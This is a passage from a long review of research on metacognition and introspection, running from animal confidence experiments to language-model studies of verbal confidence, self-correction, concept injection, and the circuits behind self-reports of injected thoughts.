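Carruthers argued in 2008 that beliefs and desires of different strengths could explain results like these without any metacognition. For example, suppose the monkey values its favorite food at 1 and the other food at 0.6. If its memory is vivid enough to lead it to the right picture 95% of the time, its desire to take the test has a strength of 0.95, and it takes the test. If the memory has faded and the monkey would be guessing, that strength is only 0.25, and it takes the other food. The strength of the memory affects the choice directly, so the monkey doesn't need to represent its memory as weak.

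Carruthers added a gatekeeping mechanism to explain why animals hold back or look for more information when a choice is close. The mechanism stops an animal from acting on the stronger of two plans when they are nearly equal. Critics replied that a mechanism that assesses the output of other mental processes is already metacognitive. The dispute seems to be mainly about what "metacognitive" means. The gatekeeper qualifies if the word covers any process that monitors and controls another, but it may not if the process has to represent the other one. Singh and colleagues faced much the same choice when they revised their definition of second-order computation.

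The clearest neural evidence comes from rats. In 2008, Adam Kepecs and colleagues trained rats to sort mixtures of two odors, and recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex whose activity matched the predictions of a confidence model. When rewards were delayed, the rats waited longer if the model predicted higher confidence. The researchers pointed out that fairly simple operations on the evidence for the choice could produce this signal.

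In a well-known pattern, an animal's confidence rises with the strength of the stimulus when it is right and falls when it is wrong. A single signal is enough to produce this pattern, even though it looks like error detection. If the evidence has the same noise as before and averages 0.2 on the correct side, its average distance from zero is 0.88 when the choice is right and 0.73 when it is wrong. With a stronger stimulus that averages 2, the distances are 2.06 and 0.37, because noise that pushes such strong evidence to the wrong side usually pushes it only just past zero. Fleming and Daw found that all three of their models reproduce the pattern, so it can't distinguish between them.

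### Readouts of what a model knows

Language models have had an equivalent of this signal since at least 2022, when Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained an extra head on a model to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know". The head predicted well, although its probabilities were less reliable on new kinds of question.

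The head is literally the kind of readout that Singh and colleagues mean. It computes a number from *h(t)*, as a sentiment head does, and the correct number depends on which model the head belongs to. It could do fairly well by learning that questions about capital cities are easy and questions about the mayors of small towns are hard, which an outsider could learn too. Because the head runs before the model answers, it can't detect errors in the answer.

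A model's stated confidence is a better parallel to human reports. The obvious first-order account is that the model bases it on the token probabilities, the numbers that determined its answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this account in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, using trivia questions and mainly Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They showed the model a question and its own short answer, then asked it to choose a phrase describing its confidence.

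Kumaran and colleagues found that the model computes its confidence before anyone asks for it, at the line break right after the answer. Each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the hidden state there can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. To test what the line break contributes, they replaced its hidden state in a high-confidence trial with the one from a low-confidence trial. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the text had not changed. Swaps between two trials with the same confidence did not produce this shift.

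They also traced the route by blocking attention between chosen positions in a shorter prompt. Preventing the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20% of the ratings, with the largest effect at layers 22 to 28. Preventing the final position, where the model gives its rating, from attending to the line break changed about 21%, mostly at layers 30 to 36. Preventing the final position from attending directly to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control condition did. So the model seems to assess the answer at the line break, store the result and retrieve it later.

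The stored signal contains more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while a linear probe on the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. The signal could still be a fuller readout of whatever produced the answer, since token probabilities only summarize the state behind them. Kumaran and colleagues have some evidence against this, because steering or disrupting the position that produces the first word of the answer had no effect on stated confidence.

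But the extra content didn't make the reports more accurate. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for average token probability. Beating token probabilities doesn't establish privileged access either. That would require a comparison with an outside classifier that reads the question and the answer, since the line break may encode some features of the text, such as how well known a person is.

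### Rejecting one's own answer

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for the signature from Fleming and Daw's models. Gemma answered about 7,200 trivia questions, always choosing the most probable token. The researchers then showed it each answer, asked whether it was correct, and let it answer again. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt.

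From these figures, about 84% of the answers that Gemma rejected were wrong. If each question had only two options, that would rule out a single signal, because confidence in the chosen answer could not fall below 0.5. But trivia questions have many possible answers, so that floor doesn't apply. If a model's best guess has a probability of 0.3 and no other guess has more than 0.1, the model should reject its answer as probably wrong, and it needs only one signal to do so. The rejections alone therefore don't rule out a single signal, although Kumaran and colleagues conclude that they do, on the grounds that a first-order system's confidence is always highest for the answer it chose.

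Other results from the study are better evidence of a second signal. A first-order system would not improve by switching from its best guess to its next best, since its own probabilities favor the first, yet Gemma's accuracy went up. The rejections also didn't follow the token probabilities. The researchers took only the wrong answers and tested how well various measures predicted which of them Gemma would reject:

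| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.48 |
| Stated confidence | 0.74 |
| Probe on the line break after the answer | 0.96 |

Token probability was no better than chance. The line break also had a causal effect on the verdict. When Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the answer so that Gemma could no longer tell right from wrong, restoring the line break's original hidden state at one layer recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing the line break's information from an intact run made no difference, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same signal. The main findings held in Qwen 2.5 7B, but both models are now well behind the best ones. The two studies also come from the same group at Google DeepMind, so an independent replication would be useful.

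If the signal is real, it could be late evidence. The line break comes after the whole answer, so the model can process the question and answer together, much as a person who can't recall a name may recognize that a suggested one is wrong. Kumaran and colleagues also make this comparison with recall and recognition, and they call the architecture second-order because the evaluation is partly independent of the process that produced the answer. The postdecisional model has that independence too, but its second sample is another observation of the world. Similarly, the judgment "Paris is the wrong answer to this question" is about Paris and the question.

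Two details of the experiments support this interpretation. Gemma was better at judging answers the researchers supplied than its own, with a *d′* of 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 for plausible substitutes and 5.08 for unrelated ones. So the evaluation works on any answer, not only the model's own. The confidence study also relies on the hidden state at the line break being identical whether the model has just generated the answer or someone has pasted it into the same prompt. The signal there can therefore indicate that the model produced the answer only through what the text says about whose answer it is.

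The most surprising claim is that the line break encodes whether the model has the knowledge to correct its mistake. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, about a third of the new answers were right. Neither stated confidence nor the other outward signs predicted which new answers would be right, but the probe did slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.61. It did much better when Gemma was replacing an answer that the researchers had supplied, at 0.81 to 0.86. The probe might be detecting a representation of the model's own knowledge, or it might be detecting a trace of the right answer, which the model has begun to retrieve while reading the wrong one. A probe could learn that such traces tend to precede successful corrections even if no state in the model represents whether it can correct the answer.

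Kumaran and colleagues checked that the probe wasn't just measuring which questions are easy for the model. Its predictions remained useful after they accounted for a version of P(IK), and the weights of the P(IK) probe were almost at right angles to those of the probe for rejections. The angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because two probes with weights at right angles can still always agree. This happens if two numbers in a hidden state always rise and fall together, and one probe reads only the first while the other reads only the second.

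Models can also act on their confidence, as Hampton's monkeys did. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemma could decline to answer, and did so mainly when an earlier measurement had put its confidence below about 39%. This is some evidence for the later use that Singh and colleagues look for, but Carruthers's explanation of the monkeys applies here too. Gemma could decline because its tendency to do so is stronger than its tendency to give any particular answer, without representing its own uncertainty.

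Fleming and Daw's test with actions suggests a further experiment. An experimenter could keep a question and answer fixed and vary only whether the prompt attributes the answer to the model or to a stranger. If the model uses its own choices as evidence, attributing the answer to the model should raise its confidence more on subjects where it is usually right than on subjects where it is often wrong. A model that judges only the answer would give the same rating under both attributions, and one that favors anything labeled as its own would raise its rating by the same amount on every subject.

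## Detecting injected concepts

In the confidence experiments, someone who read the question and answer could often guess how sure the model ought to be. Concept injection removes this difficulty because a coin flip decides whether the experimenter alters the hidden states, and the text doesn't reveal the result. A model that does better than chance at telling whether its states were altered must be getting the information from those states, and the dispute is about what it detects there.

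Since the model's own words can give the injection away, it matters whether it reports the injection before or after it mentions the concept.

### One trial in five

Lindsey told Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into their neural networks, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. He used 50 words, such as "dust" and "volcanoes". To get a vector for each word, he recorded the model's hidden state just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. The injection began just before the question and continued throughout the answer.

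A trial counted as a success only if the model's response was coherent, reported detecting a thought before naming the concept, and named the right concept. Another Claude model graded the responses. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported detecting one.

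This is far from chance, but it isn't much information. If a model said "yes" on exactly 20% of injected trials and never on others, its answers would carry about 0.11 bits of information on the coin flip, compared with 1 bit for a model that was always right. Most failures were plain denials. In one, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

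Perhaps the vector makes the model more likely to talk about the concept, and claiming to detect a thought lets it do so. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

Another of his results counts against the simplest norm detector, which responds whenever a hidden state is unusually long. Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength he normally used, and even then on only 9 of 100 trials. If length alone triggered the reports, random vectors should have worked as well as concept vectors of the same length. The negatives of concept vectors worked about as well as the originals, though at twice the usual strength, and the model's guesses about what they meant followed no pattern. Whatever detects the injections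 seems to be more sensitive to some directions than others, but it doesn't need the direction to have an obvious meaning.

### Bread

An injection might also make the model misread the prompt, as if the word had been in the text. Lindsey tested this by showing a model a sentence and injecting an unrelated concept, such as "bread", at the sentence's tokens. He then asked the model either what word it was thinking about or to copy out the sentence. All the models did both tasks well above chance, with Opus 4 and 4.1 doing best, so the injected concept had not simply replaced the text. Lindsey didn't find this very surprising, since earlier work had shown that the middle layers contain representations more abstract than the words themselves. A model could also answer the first question just by being pushed toward "bread".

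In a more interesting experiment, he asked the model for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but prefilled its answer with "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the answer an accident. But if he had injected the concept "bread" while the model read the sentence, Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the answer, and made up a reason. Injecting a different concept, or injecting "bread" after the answer, didn't have this effect.

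The model's verdict therefore depended on whether its hidden states from before the answer matched the word. This looks more like second-order computation than a bare "yes" does, because the question is about what the model intended. A simpler possible explanation is that the injection made the sentence seem to be about bread, which would make "bread" a sensible answer. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence word for word, but a person can copy a sentence correctly and still misunderstand what it is about.

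The prefill effect was strongest for injections slightly more than halfway through the network. Injecting at the layer that had worked best in the other two experiments had no effect, so the three results probably don't all come from one mechanism in Opus 4.1.

### A push toward "yes"

Lindsey tested whether injections gave Opus 4.1 a general bias toward saying "yes", and found that it didn't say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. But an experiment on a much smaller model shows that the logits can change a lot even when the answers don't.

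Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it had detected an injected thought. Without an injection, the logit for "yes" was 3.96 below the logit for "no". A strong injection at the first layer narrowed the gap by 3.19. After correcting for the model's initial preference for "no", they could have reported a detection accuracy of 97.3%. However, when they asked factual questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater, the same injection narrowed the gap by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the changes for the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999, so the effect was not specific to the question about injected thoughts. *Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post on other open models, also found that injection raised the logit for "yes" on unrelated questions.

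A shift of 3.2 logits raises the probability of "yes" on the detection question from about 2% to 32%. If "yes" starts 10 logits behind on a factual question, the same shift raises its probability from 0.005% to only 0.11%. Someone who sampled 100 answers to each question would see about 32 detections and probably no factual mistakes, and might wrongly conclude that the injection had affected only the model's reports about itself. Questions on which the model is undecided would be a much more sensitive control.

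A general push toward "yes" can't explain every result. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" layer by layer in two much larger models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Injection made "yes" less likely relative to "no" on simple factual questions, but it made "yes" more likely on the question about injected thoughts, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000 in the middle layers, even in trials where the model then answered "no".

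Hahami and colleagues also found tasks on which the small Llama did well and a push toward "yes" would not help. When they injected a concept into one of ten numbered sentences and asked which one, the model was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. When they made injections of different strengths into two sentences, it picked the stronger one up to 83% of the time, against 50% by chance. In both tasks it did well only when the injection was in the first few layers. The OLMo model that had to find one altered sentence among nine also did worse when the alteration was at a later layer.

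Hahami and colleagues call this partial introspection. The result is good evidence of privileged access, since nothing in the text indicated which sentence they had altered. It is weaker evidence of second-order computation, because attention compares positions anyway, and a sentence whose hidden states differ from its neighbors' may stand out as a sentence in a foreign language would. The model can then output that sentence's number without representing anything as a change to its own processing.

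### Injected or told

In Lindsey's main experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt contains statements such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi" but nobody alters the hidden states. A model should be able to distinguish this condition from a real injection if it detects injections specifically, but not if it detects anything unusual.

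They first let the models answer only that there had been an injection or that there hadn't. The table gives the percentage of trials on which each model claimed an injection:

| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Gaslight prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | 35.8 | 32.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 10.9 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

Gemma claimed an injection more than four times as often when the prompt told it to obsess over something as when a concept really was injected. Without that prompt, Gemma would have looked like a weaker version of Claude in the original experiment, with some detections and no false alarms. Qwen2.5 72B almost never claimed an injection, so we can't conclude much from its results.

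In the second version, the models could also answer that the experimenter had manipulated the prompt. These are the percentages for each answer, leaving out invalid ones:

| Model | What happened | "Injection" | "Prompt" | "Nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Nothing | 11.7 | 22.3 | 66.1 |
| | Injection | 40.2 | 37.6 | 21.5 |
| | Gaslight prompt | 17.3 | 27.7 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nothing | 17.2 | 20.4 | 50.8 |
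| | Injection | 28.9 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| | Gaslight prompt | 30.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| | Injection | 2.6 | 5.3 | 91.2 |
| | Gaslight prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The prompt for Llama 70B and Qwen was worded slightly differently from the one for Llama 8B. After a real injection, both Llama models named the prompt as the cause about as often as they named an injection. Singh and colleagues found that every model that reproduced Lindsey's effect in the first version, including Qwen3 32B, could not reliably tell the two manipulations apart in the second. They conclude that the reports track the presence of something unusual rather than injection in particular.

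Llama 70B's ability to tell an injection from a gaslight prompt is better described as unreliable than absent. When it reported some manipulation, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% after a gaslight prompt. This difference is in the right direction, though small compared with the variation in the results.

The table shows a bigger problem for the test. On 55% of the gaslight trials, Llama 70B said that nothing had happened, although the manipulation was in plain sight at the start of the prompt. Reading the prompt is enough to get these trials right, so the model failed at a task that needs no introspection, perhaps because it didn't connect the manipulation with the question. This makes it harder to blame its other mistakes on a lack of self-monitoring.

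Passing the test would not settle the matter either, as Singh and colleagues say. A model could have one readout that responds to added vectors and another that responds to pushy prompts, without representing its own states. Self-monitoring also doesn't require identifying the source of a disturbance. Someone who feels dizzy is aware of their own condition even if they can't tell whether a virus or the motion of a boat is causing it. The test can show that a report is less specific than its wording suggests, and does so fairly well for these models, but it can't show whether what the model does detect is a state of its own.

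### Apples

Lindsey's measure of success combines detecting a thought with naming it. Lederman and Mahowald measured the two separately, using 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither claimed to detect one in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). Both named the right concept much less often, Qwen in at most 13.9% of coherent answers at any layer and Llama in at most 12.9%.

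"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The wrong guesses were generally common, concrete, pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partly detected the injected concept, one would expect more near misses, such as "river" for "ocean".

Three further experiments suggest that detection and naming have different causes. In the first, the researchers had the model say the concept word earlier in the conversation, in place of "Ok". At one layer this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest gain in detection at any layer was 11.4 percentage points. In the second, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but for injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often.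 In the third, Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer and its right ones about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer.

An early signal probably leads the model to say "yes", and the vector then keeps pushing the model's words toward the concept until it names it. If so, naming the concept resembles Lindsey's example of the model stimulated to say "love". Lindsey requires the model to claim detection before it names the concept, but the vector could still produce the name after that claim.

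Lederman and Mahowald still call the detection introspection. They compare it with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who notice that something has affected them and then make up a plausible story about what it was. Singh and colleagues can accept these findings and ask the same question about the detection, since a signal that carries no information about content could easily be simple.

Even that part is sensitive to the prompt. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. With a strong injection at one of the better layers, 29% of its coherent answers said that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injected thought of its own more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald think that a real effect remains.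 But some of the "yes" answers must come from a tendency to say "yes" whether or not the claim is true.

### Signals that the answer leaves out

Both studies of large models injected the concept while the model was processing the question. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected it only during an earlier exchange, whose wording they had fixed in advance, and stopped before asking about it. Since the injection could not change the text and was no longer active when the question came, the model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, could detect it only by attending to its stored states from the earlier exchange.

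With a plain prompt, the injection barely changed the probability of "yes", which was 0.2% without it and 0.3% with it. The researchers then added a document that explained how a transformer can use its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also applied the output head to the hidden states of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, which shows what the model would output if it stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" rose toward 100% around layers 58 to 62, out of 64, and fell sharply in the last two or three. A signal can therefore be strong inside a model that answers "no", and low detection rates may partly reflect a tendency not to report it. They suggest that training may have taught the model to deny having unusual abilities,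 but they didn't test this.

Their control questions deal with the problem about logits better than most. A rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is very roughly 4.4 logits. A shift of that size would hardly show on factual questions to which the model is sure the answer is no. But they also asked questions on which the model was undecided, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The same shift would raise a probability of 50% to almost 99%, but the answers to these questions changed by at most 8 percentage points. Questions that the model tended to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by as much as 25.8 points, and under some prompts by more than the question about injection. So the shift varies between questions, but it also affects some that aren't about the model.

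Some results complicate the idea that models detect an injection without any access to its content. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and asked for the number of the injected one, so a simple push toward the word "death", for example, wouldn't produce the right digit. With the best prompt, the logit-lens answers carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. They were correct 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread".

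However, a lingering trace of "death" in the stored states could make that item stand out in the list, much as people find a word on a page more easily if they have just heard it. Lederman and Mahowald object that such results show only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognizes them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. In their main model, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification, which suggests a shared source, but the relationship was not significant in two larger models.

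In another version, they falsely told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights to favor some concept. With the informative document, the model distinguished injected trials from others with 84% accuracy, compared with 70% when they described the injection correctly. So the model confirmed a false description at least as readily as a true one. This supports Singh and colleagues' suspicion that the reports track some kind of disturbance, and that the rest of their content comes from the wording of the question.

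The document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so it doesn't simply teach models to introspect.

### Training a model to report

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara tested eight smaller models (0.5 to 15 billion parameters) by altering their hidden states while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions. The pooled AUROC for telling altered runs from unaltered ones was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. The test included more than 11,000 pairs of runs, enough to rule out an advantage of more than 0.15 percentage points.

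Linear probes on the hidden states still detected the alterations with 75.0% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another, and at deeper layers they made no errors on new trials. Qwen2.5 7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that Ferrara could score, but it reported less confidence in that answer when he had altered its states, with an AUROC of 0.647. As in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, other measurements picked up information about the alteration that was missing from the model's answer.

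These models are much smaller than the ones that succeeded elsewhere, and Ferrara leaves the question open for larger ones. He also trained a model to report this kind of alteration. It correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs, even though the added vectors pointed in directions not used in training. Singh and colleagues cite a similar result by Rivera and Africa, whose fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms.

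Training of this kind shows that a transformer can connect a change in its hidden states to a true report, so the earlier failures were not due to missing information or an impossible task. It is much weaker evidence of introspection. If a linear probe can already separate altered states from normal ones, training only has to connect something like that probe to the word "yes", much as an engineer would by attaching a new head to the model.

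Success with new directions is also less impressive than it sounds, because adding a vector in almost any direction makes the hidden state longer. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a randomly chosen vector is almost always nearly at right angles to the hidden state. Adding a vector of length 40 to a state of length 100 therefore gives a length of about √(100² + 40²), or 108. A norm detector with the right threshold would work equally well on directions absent from its training. The test suggested earlier, which alters the hidden state in ways other than adding vectors, would be more informative, especially if it included gaslight prompts. A model that had learned to monitor its processing should detect the alterations and not be misled by the prompts.

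### A year of replications

In December 2026, Shiller published the broadest review so far. He reran existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results he could explain without introspection. He found that other explanations account for much of what looks like metacognitive access and generally weaken the case for introspection in language models, though he thinks a definite conclusion isn't yet possible.

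Shiller also looked at how accurate answers relate to models' denials that they have any mental states. These denials make the detection rates hard to interpret. A model that has learned to say that AIs have no thoughts may deny an injection even when it has left a clear trace in the model's hidden states. But a prompt that overcomes the denial may also make the model more likely to agree with other strange claims about itself, so a higher rate of "yes" doesn't necessarily mean better detection.

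He argues that researchers with access to closed models must now show that theirs are different. Some of Lindsey's results suggest a difference. Opus 4.1 gave no false alarms, was much less sensitive to random vectors than to concepts, and changed its answer about a prefilled word only when the injected concept matched it. No explanation that works for the open models obviously covers all three results. But Lindsey's experiments didn't include a gaslight prompt, and the model normally answered no to his control questions. It would be easy to add the prompt and some questions to which the model has no settled answer, but only Anthropic can inject concepts into Claude.

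## What the circuits behind self-reports show

Experiments with injected concepts can show that something in a model responds to an altered hidden state, but very different mechanisms could produce the same answers. To tell them apart, researchers have begun to trace the path from the altered state to the answer and change parts of it. Lindsey didn't trace circuits in Claude, but he listed the simplest mechanisms that might explain his results. An anomaly detector could explain the reports of injected thoughts, and a comparison with the model's earlier prediction could explain its judgments about prefilled words. Some attention heads (the units that work side by side in each attention layer) could retrieve the injected concept while others retrieve the words of the text. A model told to think about something could mark it as worth attending to, much as it would when a story dwells on a topic.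 Lindsey suspected that several narrow circuits like these were involved, reusing mechanisms that had developed for other purposes.

If he is right, we may learn little about other kinds of self-report from the circuit behind one kind. So it helps to test whether a circuit serves several kinds of self-report, whether any computation besides the report uses its signal, and whether an experimenter can disable it without damaging the task being reported on. Any classification head would pass the third test, so passing it is evidence of self-monitoring only if the circuit also does well on the first two.

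### From an injected vector to a "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey (2026), traced the circuit behind self-reports in Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. To find which later layers mattered, they replaced the output of one feedforward network at a time with its average output when there was no injection. Replacing the output at layer 45 had the largest effect, cutting the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. Replacing the output of whole attention layers made little difference.

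A feedforward network's output mixes many signals. To separate them, the researchers used transcoders, networks that others had trained to imitate each feedforward network while splitting its activity into about 262,000 features. One can guess what a feature responds to from the texts that activate it most. Two groups of features mattered.

The "gate" features are in layers 45 to 61 and push the output toward "no". They are most active when there is no injection, and the strongest gate becomes less active whether the experimenter adds a concept vector or subtracts it. The "evidence carriers" are mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each becomes more active as the injection gets stronger in a particular direction, and this suppresses the gates. Some are specific to a subject, such as geology when the injected concept is "granite", while others respond to things like interjections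 in informal writing.

A small example shows why the circuit needs both groups. Let *x* be how far an injection has pushed the hidden state along some direction, with 0 for no injection. Two carriers cover the two ways along that direction, and the gate *g* falls when either of them rises:

$$c_+ = \max(0, x), \qquad c_- = \max(0, -x), \qquad g = \max(0,\ 3 - c_+ - c_-)$$

Suppose "yes" has a logit of 2.5 and "no" has a logit of 1 + *g*. Without an injection, *g* is 3, so "no" has the higher logit, at 4. If an injection makes *x* either 2 or −2, *g* falls to 1 and the logit for "no" falls to 2, below the 2.5 for "yes". With only one carrier, the circuit would miss one of these two injections. The real model has hundreds of thousands of carriers covering many directions.

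Macar and colleagues tested this account by intervening. In runs with an injection, they reset up to 200 gates to the values they have without one, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed values into runs without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Individual carriers have much weaker effects, and they had to reset 441,000 of them to lower detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. Removing the features that push most strongly toward "yes" did not affect detection. So the model seems to report an injection mainly because something has switched off its default "no".

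### What the anomaly is

Singh and colleagues think reports of injected concepts are consistent with generic anomaly detection, and this circuit could be an example of it. The version with two carriers measures how far a number is from zero, and nothing in it represents the model or its thoughts. Macar and colleagues also describe what they found as anomaly detection, but they disagree with Singh and colleagues about what finding an anomaly detector shows.

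The steering data rule out the crudest detectors. The length of a concept's vector hardly predicts whether the model will detect it (a correlation of −0.15), which counts against a detector that simply responds to length. Among pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, steering from either concept toward the other triggered a report in 23.3% of cases. A single direction that pushes the model toward "yes" can't explain this, because reversing the steering would push the model away from "yes".

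Other findings also fit a narrow detector that reuses mechanisms with other functions. The most important gate is active in ordinary text just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no". The model always detected "garlic" but never "silk" or "mirrors". The concepts it detects tend to lie along a direction that also separates code and concrete objects from abstract ideas and self-correction, and Macar and colleagues think the model is reusing a classifier of factual content. When they injected "irony", the model reported detecting nothing but wrote that it felt like "a character in a philosophical joke", so the injection affected its output without triggering a report of detection. A monitor of the model's own processing would presumably depend less on subject matter, though people also notice some of their mental states more easily than others.

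The prompt's text alone can also trigger the report. The model gave no false alarms when the prompt numbered the trials from 1 to 10, but when the prompt said "Trial 30", it reliably reported detecting a thought about apples.

The best sign of something richer than a yes-or-no answer comes from a steering experiment on ordinary prompts. The researchers took the average difference between detected and undetected concepts at layer 37 and added it to the model's hidden states. The model's replies became more assertive but no more surprised. They then took the difference at layer 45, after the model had processed the injection for several layers, and adding it made the replies more surprised as well. By that layer, the model seems to have computed something like novelty. But surprise can also be about the text, so an experimenter could check whether a strange sentence moves the hidden state in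 the same direction at layer 45. If it does, the signal probably doesn't mean that something has altered the model.

### What preference training adds

Before post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about as often with one. The gates' characteristic pattern was also much weaker. (The researchers measured it with a transcoder trained on the finished assistant, so they may have missed features that only the earlier model has.)

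To find the stage at which detection appears, Macar and colleagues used the published checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B. Training the model to imitate good answers left it with many false alarms. They almost disappeared after direct preference optimization, in which the model sees two answers to the same prompt and learns to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The researchers then trained several versions of their own. The four in the table all started from the checkpoint that had learned only by imitation:

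| Training data | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | +14.4 |
| The same pairs, with the preference assigned at random | +0.6 |
| The same pairs, with every preference reversed | −21.8 |
| Preferred answers only | −13.5 |

The pairs came from a general-purpose dataset. Pairs about mathematics alone produced some detection, as did pairs in various languages. Training on mathematics could well teach a model when to say "no", but it would be odd if it taught the model to monitor its hidden states. Rubin and colleagues' results point the same way, since an OLMo model without post-training could usually say which sentence they had altered. The comparison is loose because they used a slightly different version of the model and altered a much earlier layer. Still, it suggests that preference training does more to give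 the model a sensible default answer than to give it access to its states. Macar and colleagues did not identify how the training has its effect.

The researchers also found ways to make the finished model report more injections. Removing the direction in its hidden states that drives refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, but it also raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The gates kept their pattern after the removal, so they aren't part of the refusal mechanism. Adding a learned bias vector worked better. The researchers trained this fixed vector on 400 concepts to bring out the correct report, then added it at layer 29 in every run. On 100 other concepts, it raised detection by about 75 percentage points without causing any false alarms.

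The vector made other self-reports worse, though they should have improved if it had strengthened a general self-monitor. In one test, the model had to tell its own earlier replies from replies that someone else had written for it. With the vector, the share of foreign replies it recognized fell from 36.3% to 16.1%. Another test used exam questions with hints that changed the model's answer. With the vector, the rate at which the model acknowledged the hint fell from 37.5% to 21.5% on one set of questions and from 44.6% to 19.4% on another.

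This evidence against a shared self-monitor is not very strong. The vector was trained on short, confident statements, and it roughly halved the length of the model's answers, which would hurt any task that needs careful reflection. It also suppressed the main gate by itself and shifted the computation to later layers. The results may therefore reflect the vector's effects more than how the original circuit works.

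There is little evidence so far that other computations use the gates' signal. Most of the gates lie close to the output, and their measured effect is on the choice between "yes" and "no". The model can still name the injected concept without them. When the researchers reset the gates but began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, it named the right concept 46.2% of the time, down from 57.7%. However, naming the concept is also a report about the injection. The experiment has no separate task, such as judging dots on a screen, that the model could still do after losing the ability to report on it.

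### Gate heads and router heads

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, by Zou, Sun and colleagues, reports a two-part circuit in three smaller models. The prompt listed ten words, each with a label such as a digit. The researchers either added a concept vector at one of the words or changed nothing, and the model had to give the altered word's label or answer "none" if no word was altered. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't get clues from its own writing.

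Here attention heads do much of the work, as one would expect when information has to travel from the altered word to the end of the prompt. In each model, the researchers found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers that affect whether it reports an alteration, and one or two later "router heads" that affect which word it names. (These gates are a different thing from the gate features in Gemma 3 27B, although both help determine whether a report comes out.) The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model answered "none" although a vector had been added:

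| Model | No intervention on the heads | Gate heads reset to their values without an injection | Gate heads reset, router heads given their values from an injected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37.7 | 81.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
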